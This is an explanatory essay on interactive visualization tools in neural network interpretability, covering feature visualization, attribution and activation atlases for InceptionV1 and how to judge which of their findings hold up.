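# Interactive visualization tools in neural network interpretability and the durability of their findings

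## What the tools show and what counts as a durable finding

Neural network interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. The network does this through a long series of simple arithmetic steps that depend on millions of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically by correcting the network's errors on examples, so even the people who built a network can't tell from the weights alone how it recognizes a dog. From about 2015 to 2021, researchers, many of them at Google and OpenAI, used images to try to find out. They synthesized images that strongly activate a single part of a network, arranged whole layers into zoomable maps, and built websites where anyone could browse thousands of parts one at a time.

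The tools produced vivid pictures, but it is harder to establish whether they amounted to knowledge. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition, and that in some cases this had already caused "illusory progress". To judge that criticism, we need to know what the tools display and have a standard for deciding which claims held up.

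### An image classifier, layer by layer

An image classifier takes in a photograph and gives one score for each category on a fixed list. Most of the work with visual explorers concerned a single classifier, InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced this network under the name GoogLeNet. It takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes it through 22 layers with weights to produce 1,000 scores.

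A typical layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and replaces every negative result with zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the result is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

This number a is an activation. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that a layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. A layer's output is therefore a three-dimensional block of numbers. Two axes give the position, and the third gives the channel, or which detector produced the number. Layer 4b (mixed4b) is near the middle of the network and has 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels, so a single photo produces 100,352 activations there. "4b:409" means channel 409 in that layer. A unit is a single neuron, or a whole channel that researchers treat as one detector.

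Layers near the input respond mostly to textures and simple patterns, middle layers to things like eyes, leaves and water, and the last layers to something close to the final categories.

At each position, the 512 activations of layer 4b form a vector h in a 512-dimensional space. A direction v in that space is a mixture of units in fixed proportions, and the dot product h·v measures how much of the mixture is present. The simplest direction is a single unit, with weight 1 on one channel and 0 on the others. Mixtures matter because training does not necessarily give each feature (a property of the input that the network responds to) its own unit. Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

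After the last convolutional layer the network averages over positions, which leaves 1,024 numbers. A final weighted sum turns these into a raw score, or logit, z_k for each class k. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A class's probability can rise just because the logits of other classes fall, so researchers who want to know what counts as evidence for a class tend to work with logits.

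The 1,000 categories come from ImageNet, which held 14,197,122 labeled photographs in 21,841 categories in August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The yearly competition used only these 1,000, with one label per photo and pictures from Flickr and other search engines. InceptionV1 won its classification task in 2014. About a hundred of the categories are kinds of dog, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that InceptionV1 contains a large number of units for dog features.

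Researchers also chose GoogLeNet partly because its neurons seemed easy to interpret. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article, describes them as seeming "unusually semantically meaningful", for reasons its authors were still investigating. The choice was sensible, but it means that claims about the legibility of other networks need separate evidence.

### Three views of one unit

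An explorer is a website or program that gives each unit a page. OpenAI launched one called Microscope in 2020, which covered the significant layers of eight vision networks. According to InfoQ (2020), it displayed synthetic images, photographs that made a unit fire strongly, and plots of the unit's response to families of artificial stimuli. Other interfaces added attribution, an estimate of how much a unit contributed to the network's answer.

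Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk from 2020, took 4b:409 as an example of how these displays work together. (Chris Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI and is the first author of *Zoom In*.)

Dataset examples are the photos, out of a large set run through the network, that activate a unit most strongly. For 4b:409 they suggest a dog-head detector, but Olah asked how anyone could know that it wasn't a snout detector with a wide field of view, or a detector for a fur texture found only on heads. The photos aren't enough to tell, because dogs' heads include snouts and head fur, so all three detectors would respond most strongly to much the same photos.

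Feature visualization gets around part of the problem by generating a synthetic image. Software starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. What appears in the result is there because it increased the activation, whereas a photograph also contains things that just happened to be in the frame. For unit 4b:409, the process produced a snout, eyes and fur in a coherent arrangement. Olah concluded that the unit responds to the combination, "something more like a dog head".

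This is better evidence than the photos alone, though a single synthetic image can also mislead. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a unit one layer earlier, 4a:143, whose synthetic image contained two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. But when the software generated a deliberately varied set of images for the unit, some had no eyes, and in one the edges curved upward. The unit was better described as a detector of fur texture, and the dataset examples broadly supported this. One was a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. The photos helped correct a mistake caused by a synthetic image, the reverse of what happened with 4b:409.

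Neither display gives any information about whether a unit matters to the final answer. Attribution is an attempt to estimate that. In the simple version that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses, a neuron's contribution to class k is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the class's logit rises as the activation rises:

contribution = a × ∂z_k/∂a.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3, and the "Labrador retriever" logit rises by 0.2 for each unit of extra activation. The neuron's estimated contribution is then 0.6. Adding up a channel's contributions at all 196 positions of layer 4b gives an estimate for the whole channel. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a blog post about the article, gives the example of a network detecting a floppy ear, which raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". For 4b:409, the same calculation estimates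 how far its response to one photo pushed the network toward one breed or another.

The formula treats everything between the unit and the output as linear, which it usually isn't. The article itself acknowledges that there is reason to think no existing attribution method is quite right. According to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), the average estimates for early layers are very small and the top classes "fairly arbitrary", because a texture alone is weak evidence of what the object is. The direct way to check an attribution is to intervene by changing the unit and seeing what happens to the output. In an example from Olah's talk, his team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right.

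### Four tests of durability

Olah, in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a later talk, recalled a colleague of many years who told him, matter-of-factly, that all interpretability research was "bullshit". The way to answer that colleague is to point to durable findings, claims precise enough to be wrong that have survived later tests by other methods, models or people. Four questions help to pick them out:

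1. Did someone state the claim so that it could fail?
2. Did anyone check it with something other than the picture that suggested it?
3. Have other people, models or tools reproduced it?
4. Does later work depend on it?

No measurement would count against the claim "InceptionV1 understands dogs," so it can't be tested. A testable claim is that unit 4b:409 responds to a snout, eyes and fur in their normal arrangement, and much less to any of them alone, because a researcher can paste a snout on a gray background and measure the activation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for claims meant to help engineers repair a model. Such claims need a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. The paper also restates Morcos and Leavitt's complaint that visualizations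 of network components often work as descriptive aids and never become testable claims. Enthusiasts don't really dispute the standard, only how much of the work met it. Olah and Cammarata's essay holds that claims about circuits, small groups of connected units, are falsifiable because a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights.

An example from Lee and colleagues shows why an independent check is needed. Suppose a translation model's training data includes no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that fires for "doctor" will also fire for "man", and more examples from the same data can't show which concept it detects. That requires sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs. The same problem arises in telling a snout detector from a dog-head detector in images. For high-level units like these, Olah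 and colleagues suggest rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from many angles, though they already consider a synthetic image together with dataset examples quite a strong argument.

The strength of evidence needed depends on the claim. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of evidence. Observing that two things occur together supports a claim of association. Changing one and measuring the other supports a claim about the effects of that change under the conditions tested. A claim about what would have happened in a specific case if something inside the model had been different needs stronger evidence still. Evidence from a lower level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. Dataset examples are evidence of association. A synthetic image is evidence that certain pixels activate the unit, but it doesn't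 show whether the unit affects the model's answer. Together, they support the claim that 4b:409 responds to dog heads, but not the claim that InceptionV1 relies on 4b:409 to recognize dogs.

Reproduction matters more than usual here because explorers make it easy to look at so many things. InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 neurons, and in 2020 Olah's team thought it understood about 3,000 of them quite well. Anyone who browses thousands of neurons will find some striking pictures, and *Feature Visualization* reports that even random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the situation in interpretability to psychology's replication crisis, in which questionable research practices produced widespread false positives. Its title alludes to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon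 because the analysis tested thousands of points without correcting for their number.

To reproduce a finding, researchers must also be looking at the same neuron in the same model. When OpenAI announced Microscope, it joked about having to ask which of the five versions of InceptionV1 a colleague meant, and it offered a link for every neuron as the remedy. Testing a finding with a different tool is a stronger check than viewing the same page again. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied a newer technique, which breaks activations down into a larger set of features, to layers 4a to 4e of InceptionV1. Each of these layers has several parallel branches, and the paper reports examples of branch specialization, the tendency of related features to gather in the same branch, in all five layers. That result concerns how the layers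 are organized, so it neither strengthens nor weakens the claim about 4b:409.

A later claim depends on a finding if the claim would have to change were the finding wrong, so a citation alone isn't enough. OpenAI's announcement gives an example in the claim that 4c:447 is a car detector built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). If 4b:373 turned out to respond to any dark circle, the account of 4c:447 would need rewriting. Of the four tests, dependence is the weakest evidence of truth, since a field can build on a mistake for years, but it does identify the findings that somebody had a reason to recheck.

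### Four kinds of output

Work with these tools can leave behind four different things, and they don't fail in the same way.

| Output | Example | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about one network | 4b:409, in one trained copy of InceptionV1, responds to dog heads | Other inputs that excite the unit just as strongly |
| A fact about many networks | Vision networks of different designs form curve detectors | Ordinary vision networks without them |
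| A reusable method | Optimizing an image to excite a unit | Images that regularly mislead people about the unit |
| An illustration | The synthetic dog head as a label for 4b:409 | Nothing, since it contains no claim |

It is easiest to overreach when generalizing from one network to many. Olah and his co-authors found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four vision networks with different designs, but called their evidence for universal features anecdotal. They pointed out that a fur-texture detector in one network might correlate closely with a dog-body detector in another even though the two differ in important ways.

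Illustrations are useful for teaching and for suggesting hypotheses. Olah's 2020 slides describe synthetic images as "variable names", more memorable and informative than a string like 4b:409. Asked about the images at a later talk, Olah said they provided some evidence of what a neuron does, but not decisive evidence. A picture can also preserve distinctions that a word would lose. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears they respond to. OpenAI credits fast browsing with the discovery of high-low frequency detectors, units that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and coarse patterns on the other. The team hadn't expected them and at first found them confusing.

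*Zoom In* uses Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* as its historical example. This seventeenth-century book of drawings included the first picture of a cell. Microscopes had languished for around fifty years before it, and its purely qualitative drawings helped turn them into scientific instruments. The essay also quotes three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Nobody could have identified the mistaken claim from Hooke's drawings.

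## 2009 to 2019: synthetic images of neurons and maps of whole layers

The synthetic dog head for unit 4b:409 came from a procedure called activation maximization. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) to find out what units beyond the first layer respond to. Researchers could already display a first-layer unit's weights as an image, since it has one weight per pixel. Deeper units take their input from other units, so their weights don't form a picture of anything.

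Dataset examples would have left open how many to keep and what they have in common, so the team held the network's weights fixed and looked for the best possible input:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for image x, and ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector of pixel values. Without a limit on length, the problem may have no solution. For example, a first-layer unit computes w·x + b before any further function, so scaling up the pixel values can increase the result indefinitely. With the limit, the best input for that unit is ρw/‖w‖, which is its weights, rescaled. The method therefore gives the familiar picture of the weights in the first layer, and it can also be applied to layers where nobody can write down a formula for the best input.

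For those layers, software has to search:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose.
4. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction of the gradient, then rescale the image to length ρ.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising by much.

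This is gradient ascent. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but it changes the weights and leaves the images alone.

Erhan's networks were small and were trained on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images. Gradient ascent can stop at a lower peak instead of the highest one, so the team tried nine random starts per unit. To their surprise, most runs ended at roughly the same pattern with nearly the same activation. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units, and it mostly activated the unit it came from. But with 20 × 20 patches, the runs no longer ended at the same pattern, and the team suspected that the method had worked earlier because the data was so simple. A 20 × 20 patch has 400 numbers, compared with 150,528 in an input to InceptionV1.

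### Bananas, dumbbells and DeepDream

In the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) applied the idea to networks that classify full-size photos. They started from noise and adjusted the image to raise the network's score for "banana". This didn't work very well until they required the image to have statistics like those of natural photos, where neighboring pixels tend to be similar. Such a constraint is called a regularizer, and finding better ones became the main task of feature visualization.

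The post's best-known example is a set of images for "dumbbell", all of which included a muscular arm. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the network may never have been trained on a photo of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This is a good hypothesis because it predicts that the network will do worse on dumbbells lying on the floor, though the synthetic images couldn't confirm that prediction.

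The post also described a looser technique, which Google's researchers later called DeepDream. They started from an ordinary photo, picked a layer, and amplified whatever that layer was already responding to. *Feature Visualization* gives a version that maximizes the sum of the squares of the layer's activations. Because the derivative of a² is 2a, a unit with a high activation gets a bigger push than one with a low activation. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more birdlike, which activates the bird units more, and the process repeats until there is a detailed bird in the sky. A network trained mostly on pictures of animals added animals throughout the photos.

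The team also ran this from noise, and described the images as "purely the result of the neural network". That is too strong, because starting from noise removes the influence of the photo but not the influence of any constraint on the image.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularizers because earlier images had been hard to recognize. It also came with an early interactive explorer, which displayed a network's activations live as a user moved things around in front of a webcam. Unlike a gallery of fixed images, this tool let a user who suspected that a unit detected faces test the idea by covering their face and watching the activation.

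### Choosing what to maximize

By 2017 the same procedure could serve several purposes, depending on which number the software tried to raise. *Feature Visualization* lists five options.

| Target | Number to raise | What the image is meant to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position | What excites the detector at that spot |
| Channel | The channel's activation at all positions | What the detector responds to anywhere |
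| Layer | The sum of squared activations | What the layer as a whole amplifies (DeepDream) |
| Class logit | z_k, before the softmax | Evidence for a class |
| Class probability | p_k, after the softmax | An input with a high probability for a class |

Most of the article's images use the channel version. For classes, optimizing the logit gave better-looking images than optimizing the probability. The usual explanation is that the software can raise a class's probability just by suppressing the other classes. Another possible explanation in the article is that the softmax makes the optimization harder.

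### Why unconstrained images look like noise

Maximizing a unit's activation without constraints usually produces an image full of high-frequency patterns, where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. The unit responds strongly to the image, but a person can't recognize anything in it. Tuning the step size doesn't help. After a very long run, some of what the unit detects in ordinary photos tends to appear beneath the noise.

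Part of the reason is that training only tests the network on photographs, which are a tiny fraction of all possible images. Gradient ascent can produce any image, including kinds for which the network's behavior never affected its training. *Feature Visualization* links the patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier fail.

The network's design also contributes. Many layers skip positions to save computation. Suppose a layer reads three neighboring pixels at a time and moves along by two, so that its windows cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each belong to two windows, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 belong to only one, so the gradient tends to be larger at every other pixel. In two dimensions this produces a checkerboard, which thousands of steps along the gradient will add to the image. The article describes this as an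 important part of the explanation, but says that the patterns are not fully understood.

### The regularizers

The most direct remedy is to penalize high frequencies. The software then maximizes h(x) − λR(x), where R measures roughness and λ sets the weight of the penalty. One common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, a row with a single edge, 0, 0, 1, 1, has a total variation of 1, and a flat gray row has a total variation of 0. The method therefore penalizes noise more than edges, but it still penalizes edges. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect and a similar drawback. A bilateral filter, which blurs while preserving edges, does slightly better.

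Another approach is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops activating a neuron when it moves by a pixel or two, but a picture of a snout still activates a snout detector. Researchers call this transformation robustness, and even small movements proved very effective.

The strongest regularizers are learned priors. The researcher trains a second network to generate realistic images, then searches only among the images it can produce. The results can look like photographs, but *Feature Visualization* points out that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

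The article's own main contribution was more a change of coordinates than a penalty. Instead of adjusting pixels, the software adjusts the strengths of waves of different frequencies that add up to the image, scaled so that each frequency carries equal energy. It also replaces red, green and blue with color mixtures that are uncorrelated in the training photos. This technique, called preconditioning in optimization, leaves the best possible image the same but changes the route that gradient ascent takes toward it. In practice the search stops long before reaching that image, so the route has a large effect on the picture. The authors couldn't tell whether preconditioning only sped up the search or also acted as a regularizer. Images kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggested that it only sped up the search. But when they switched off every other regularizer, preconditioning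 also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

Their standard recipe took 2,560 steps. At each step, the software padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. Anyone who wants to reproduce a picture needs these details, because a different recipe can produce a different picture.

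### Asking for several different images

Even a faithful image may show only one of several things that excite a unit. The varied images that corrected the first impression of 4a:143, the fur-texture unit, came from adding a diversity term to the objective. The software optimizes a batch of images together, and the term raises the score when they differ.

To measure the difference, it first summarizes each image by a table called a Gram matrix. The entry for channels i and j is

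G_ij = Σ a_i(x, y) a_j(x, y),

where the sum runs over all positions (x, y) and a_i is the activation of channel i. The entry is large when the two channels tend to be active in the same places, so the table records something like the image's texture and ignores where things are. The diversity term is then

C = −Σ cos(G_a, G_b),

summed over all pairs of different images a and b, with each table treated as one long vector. Two images with identical textures have a cosine of 1 and incur the largest penalty.

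For unit 5a:9, the diversity term turned a single synthetic image into a set showing different kinds of balls. For 4e:55, the set contained cats, foxes and cars, which made it a clear case of a polysemantic neuron. But the term can also introduce irrelevant details. The article's example is eyes, which had also misled people about 4a:143. The term can also divide things unnaturally. A person would like to see soccer balls in one image and golf balls in another, but nothing in the method enforces that division. Dataset examples remain the better guide to the variety in real photos.

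### How much of the picture comes from the network

A regularized image shows what a unit responds to most among the kinds of image the regularizer allows, rather than among all possible images. How much this restriction matters depends on the regularizer.

Random shifts and penalties on roughness contain no information about dogs, so if an image made with them has a snout and two eyes in the right places, that arrangement must have come from the network's weights. These regularizers do affect how smooth the image is and how large its parts are. The color adjustment also brings in some statistics from the training photos, so a visualization's content is more reliable evidence about the network than its colors, which deserve little weight.

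A learned prior can add features to an image that the unit doesn't respond to. Suppose a unit responds only to fur. A generator that has learned from photos may be unable to produce fur without an animal underneath it, so its image for the unit would include a head, and the unit would look like a head detector. Dataset examples have the same problem. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum from no regularization to dataset examples, with the risk of misleading correlations growing as the images become more realistic. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* avoided generative priors so that whatever appeared in an image would be causally linked to the neuron's activation.

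Regularizers can also mislead by leaving things out. A unit that relies on a fine texture may get a smooth picture. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) notes more generally that penalizing unnatural inputs can make the pattern represent the network less faithfully. The noise that regularizers remove strongly activates the unit. Researchers can reasonably ignore it when studying how the network handles photographs, but not when studying how an attacker could fool the network.

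Researchers chose between recipes for synthetic images mostly by looking at the results. The 2015 paper with the webcam tool presented its images as "qualitatively clearer", and *Feature Visualization* said its preconditioned images "seem a lot better", while noting that fair comparisons were hard. Clearer images make it easier to form a hypothesis, but they aren't necessarily more accurate, since units that respond to a jumble of things should produce jumbled images. Later researchers tested the images on people and on deliberately altered networks. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered networks so that the units' synthetic images showed arbitrary pictures, while the networks classified photos almost exactly as before.

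### Adding attribution

A gallery of unit visualizations doesn't explain why a network made a particular decision. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* tried to connect units to decisions by treating feature visualization and attribution as parts that a designer could combine in one interface.

The simplest combination is a semantic dictionary. For one position in one photo, the interface lists the channels with the highest activations and shows each channel's synthetic image beside its activation. The user sees a picture of a dog's head with a bar next to it instead of "Channel 409: 8.2". The interface can also synthesize one image for the whole activation vector at each position and arrange these images in a grid over the photo, each scaled by the length of its vector. The grid shows roughly what the layer detected and where.

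Attribution links grid cells and channels to the network's answer. Hovering over a grid cell shows the classes it supported, and hovering over a channel shows where in the photo it was active. A user can also trace a channel back to the channels in an earlier layer that contributed most to it. The authors trusted attribution between adjacent layers most, because the calculation is close to linear. For layers further apart, they relied on their experience that attributions from high-level features were fairly consistent.

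All this produces far too much to look at, so the team grouped neurons with non-negative matrix factorization. Layer 4b's activations for one photo form a matrix A with 196 rows, one per position, and 512 columns, one per channel. The method finds two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

A ≈ P × C,

where P has 196 rows and k columns, and C has k rows and 512 columns. With k = 6, each of six groups gets a map of where it is active (its column of P) and a recipe of channels (its row of C). A user can take in six groups, one of which might cover the dog's ears and another the grass.

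The groups are calculated separately for each photo, so they help explain a single decision but are a poor basis for a durable finding. A claim about the "ear group" in one photo can't simply be rechecked on another, because the second photo may have no corresponding group.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls its interfaces "speculative" and devotes a section to whether neurons have consistent meanings and whether attribution works. It defines a trustworthy interface as one that doesn't lead users to false conclusions about the model. It also warns that training a model to look good in such an interface may not make the model good. The accompanying code may have mattered as much as the interfaces. According to Google's post about the article, the team released Lucid, its visualization library, with notebooks that let people reproduce the images in a browser without installing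 anything.

### Building an activation atlas

Neurons rarely act alone, and a grid for one photo covers only one photo. Shan Carter and four co-authors wanted an overview of the combinations of neurons that commonly occur across a whole dataset. Their method in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* has five steps:

1. Run one million ImageNet training photos through InceptionV1. For the chosen layer, record the activation vector at one random position in each photo, avoiding the edges.
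2. Use a layout algorithm, UMAP or t-SNE, to give every vector two coordinates, so that similar vectors tend to end up close together on a flat map.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average all the vectors in each cell.
4. Synthesize an image for each average vector and place it in its cell. Optionally, make the cell larger if it holds more vectors.
5. Label each cell with the class that its vectors support most.

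The labels come from attribution. The estimated contribution of a vector h to a class k is h · ∇z_k, where ∇z_k lists the rates at which the class's logit rises with each activation in h. This sums the single-neuron formula, activation times rate, over all channels at one position. The software computes the contribution for all 1,000 classes and averages the results for each class over the vectors in the cell. The whole process took several minutes to several hours, and 100,000 vectors were often enough.

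Step 4 needs a slightly different objective. The goal is an image whose activation vector h points in the same direction as the cell's average v. Maximizing the dot product h·v isn't quite right, because h can score well by being long while pointing somewhere else. Carter's team used

score = (h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ,

which equals the dot product times the n-th power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. Take v = (1, 0) and n = 2, and compare two candidates. For h = (3, 4), the dot product is 3 and the length of h is 5, so the score is 3³/5² = 27/25 = 1.08. For h = (2.9, 0), the dot product is only 2.9, but the score is 2.9³/2.9² = 2.9. The plain dot product would narrowly favor (3, 4), most of which has nothing to do with v. The new score strongly favors the vector that points the right way.

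Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) explain in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* that the cosine alone wouldn't work either, because it ignores length. For example, h = (0.01, 0) would count as a perfect match even though the units are barely active. They reused the objective with an exponent of 4 to test which pairs of InceptionV1 units can be active at the same time. One pair, which responds to gratings of opposite orientation, can almost never be active together.

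Carter's team also found that "whitening" the activation space, or rescaling it so that no direction varies more than another, could improve the images. They said they didn't yet understand why.

### What the atlas displayed

In the atlas of layer 4c, about halfway through the network, animal heads in one corner shade into fur, then legs, then the ground under them, then beaches and open water. Text, people, fruit and buildings have their own regions. Watery cells without any animal in them support the labels "starfish" and "hippopotamus", presumably because photos of those animals contain so much water.

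Comparing layers gives a sense of how the network develops concepts. Layer 4a has a single vague region for mammals, and by 4b people and other animals have separate regions. Sand and water are distinct in 4c, and both support the class "sandbar". By 5b, the last layer before classification, a single cell combines them. For "fireboat", an atlas of layer 4d highlights windows, cranes and water as separate clusters. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than they support "fireboat", and the water helps to tell the two classes apart. The authors acknowledged cherry-picking this example for brevity.

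They also made atlases for one class at a time, by keeping only the vectors that contribute to it. This is where the most testable finding came from. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", the shark side included an image that looked like a baseball, with attribution toward "baseball". They inferred that the network was using one detector both for red stitching on a white ball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. In the same way, a detector associated with "steam locomotive" seemed to respond to divers' air tanks and to help separate "scuba diver" from "snorkel". They called such detectors "multi-use" features. (Researchers later proposed superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, as an explanation.)

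### The baseball test

If the inference is right, adding a baseball to a photo of a grey whale should change the model's label to "great white shark". In the example that Carter's team displayed, a small baseball changed the top class to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". The team also took a photo labeled "snorkel" and added something that resembled the round, shiny, metallic image from the "scuba diver" side of the comparison. In a third test, they added noodles to a photo of a frying pan, which should have changed the label to "wok". The noodles were less effective, as the atlas had suggested, since its noodle cells lay closer to the middle of the comparison.

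They then tested sets of ten hand-designed patches on a larger scale, using 1,000 ImageNet training images of the original class. The patches changed the classification to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images, and in about 1 in 2 when they could choose the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size. As a control, they compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check whether covering part of the whale was enough to change the classification from "grey whale".

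This is the atlas's only quantitative test, and it is a fairly good one. The prediction was specific and seemed unlikely, and the network's output could have proved it wrong. The network chose the class named in advance 40% of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes, which is too often to be luck. The test also involved changing the input rather than only inspecting the map.

This evidence supports less than it might appear to. A noise patch rules out the explanation that the baseball merely hides the whale, but it doesn't show how well people would have done by guessing patches from the class names or from photos of sharks. Someone could probably think of noodles in a pan without an atlas. Choosing the best corner and size gives each patch more chances to succeed, so the lower figure is the fairer summary. The authors cautioned that not every pair of classes yields such patches, that not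 every image in the atlas is effective, and that they had tested one model. Adversarial patches, which software optimizes to fool a network, work far more reliably, and the authors thought a different approach would be better for finding weaknesses systematically. They claimed that the atlas had revealed these patches before anyone knew to look for them, and the baseball example supports that claim.

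### What the map distorts

The patch test covered individual cells and their labels but not the layout, which makes an atlas look like a map and is its least dependable part.

A two-dimensional map of a layer unavoidably distorts some distances. At most three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance from one another, while 513 points can in a space of 512 dimensions. If a layer had 513 equally dissimilar features, any two-dimensional map would have to place some closer together than others, and those differences in distance would mean nothing. UMAP and t-SNE are designed to keep close neighbors together, but they don't preserve many of the other distances. If two kinds of fur are adjacent on the map, that is some evidence that they are similar in the layer, but the distance between fruit and buildings is little evidence of how different they are.

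The same goes for smooth paths. Carter's team traced one line through the atlas along which the number of people in the frame seemed to grow, and another from water to beach to rocky cliffs. They noted that they had drawn these lines on the finished map and didn't necessarily know what the paths looked like in the original space.

An atlas also depends on its settings. UMAP and t-SNE can give different results on the same data, and changing the parameters of either can greatly change the final picture. The choice of grid is somewhat arbitrary too. Each cell shows an average of activations, and averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), a mixture that may never have occurred in any photo. A coarse grid can therefore hide features or blend them. A careful user would make several atlases with different settings and trust only what appears in all of them.

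The team considered a more principled alternative to the grid. Clustering algorithms such as k-means group the vectors in the original space, before any flattening, so the center of each group is sure to be near vectors that the network produced, which is not guaranteed for grid cells on a flattened map. The team tried k-means, spherical k-means and DBSCAN and rejected all three because the images were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". The grid also made zooming easier, which is a fair reason to prefer it for an interface. But as with the regularizers, the team chose a method by how the pictures looked, and this time it chose the one with the weaker link to the data.

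*TopoAct* (2019) mapped the same network in another way, using activation vectors from 300,000 images. It sorts the vectors into overlapping clusters and draws a graph that links clusters that share members. The graph reveals branches and loops that are hard to detect with the usual flattening methods. But *TopoAct* has the same difficulty with averages, and some of its synthetic images for clusters are abstract and hard to interpret.

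Carter's team listed further limits that no choice of settings would fix. An atlas contains only what occurred in the sampled photos. It loses the compositional structure of the layer, so it can't show combinations of features that the sample lacks. Atlases of two layers don't line up, and similar features land in unrelated places. Atlases of two models don't line up either, and the team wrote that it was hard to learn anything from comparing those of slightly different models. They considered this one reason atlases were inadequate for helping researchers improve their models.

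### Who has used atlases since

Six months later, *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (Gilboa and Gur-Ari, 2019) nevertheless used atlases to compare networks that differed in width, meaning the number of neurons in a layer. On handwritten digits, a network with 20 neurons in its next-to-last layer and one with 2,048 both reached 99.0% accuracy, but their atlases differed. The wide network's atlas separated 4s with a closed top from other 4s, 2s with a loop from plain 2s, and 7s with a crossbar from 7s without one. The narrow network's atlas showed none of these distinctions. The synthetic images for individual neurons, however, looked less like digits in the wide network.

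The two researchers looked for structure that was present in one atlas and absent from the other, a less strict comparison than matching the atlases cell by cell. They also built a dataset with known structure by shifting each digit sideways by every possible amount. In the wide network's UMAP layout, each digit formed a ring, and the position around the ring corresponded to the size of the shift, a meaning the researchers could check because they knew the shifts.

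The paper is valuable because the atlas led Gilboa and Gur-Ari to a claim that can be tested without one. They reasoned that if wide networks retain extra information, it should help with new tasks. To test this, they trained networks on one task, froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on another. In one experiment, the networks first learned to sort photos into three broad categories and then had to distinguish finer ones within them. Accuracy on the original task hardly depended on width, while accuracy on the new task rose considerably with it, averaged over five random starts. The claim survived this first test, although Gilboa and Gur-Ari recognized that some of the effect in the digit experiment may be due to narrow layers having fewer neurons than the images have pixels.

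The most thorough recent use of activation atlases is in medicine. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made atlases of a vision transformer that classifies microscope images of stained tissue. Vision transformers are a newer type of network than InceptionV1. They followed the 2019 method with t-SNE for the layout, but each image's activation had to match the average for its grid cell as closely as possible, not just in direction. Four pathologists then labeled the grid cells without knowing a correct answer, since a blend of activations may not have one.

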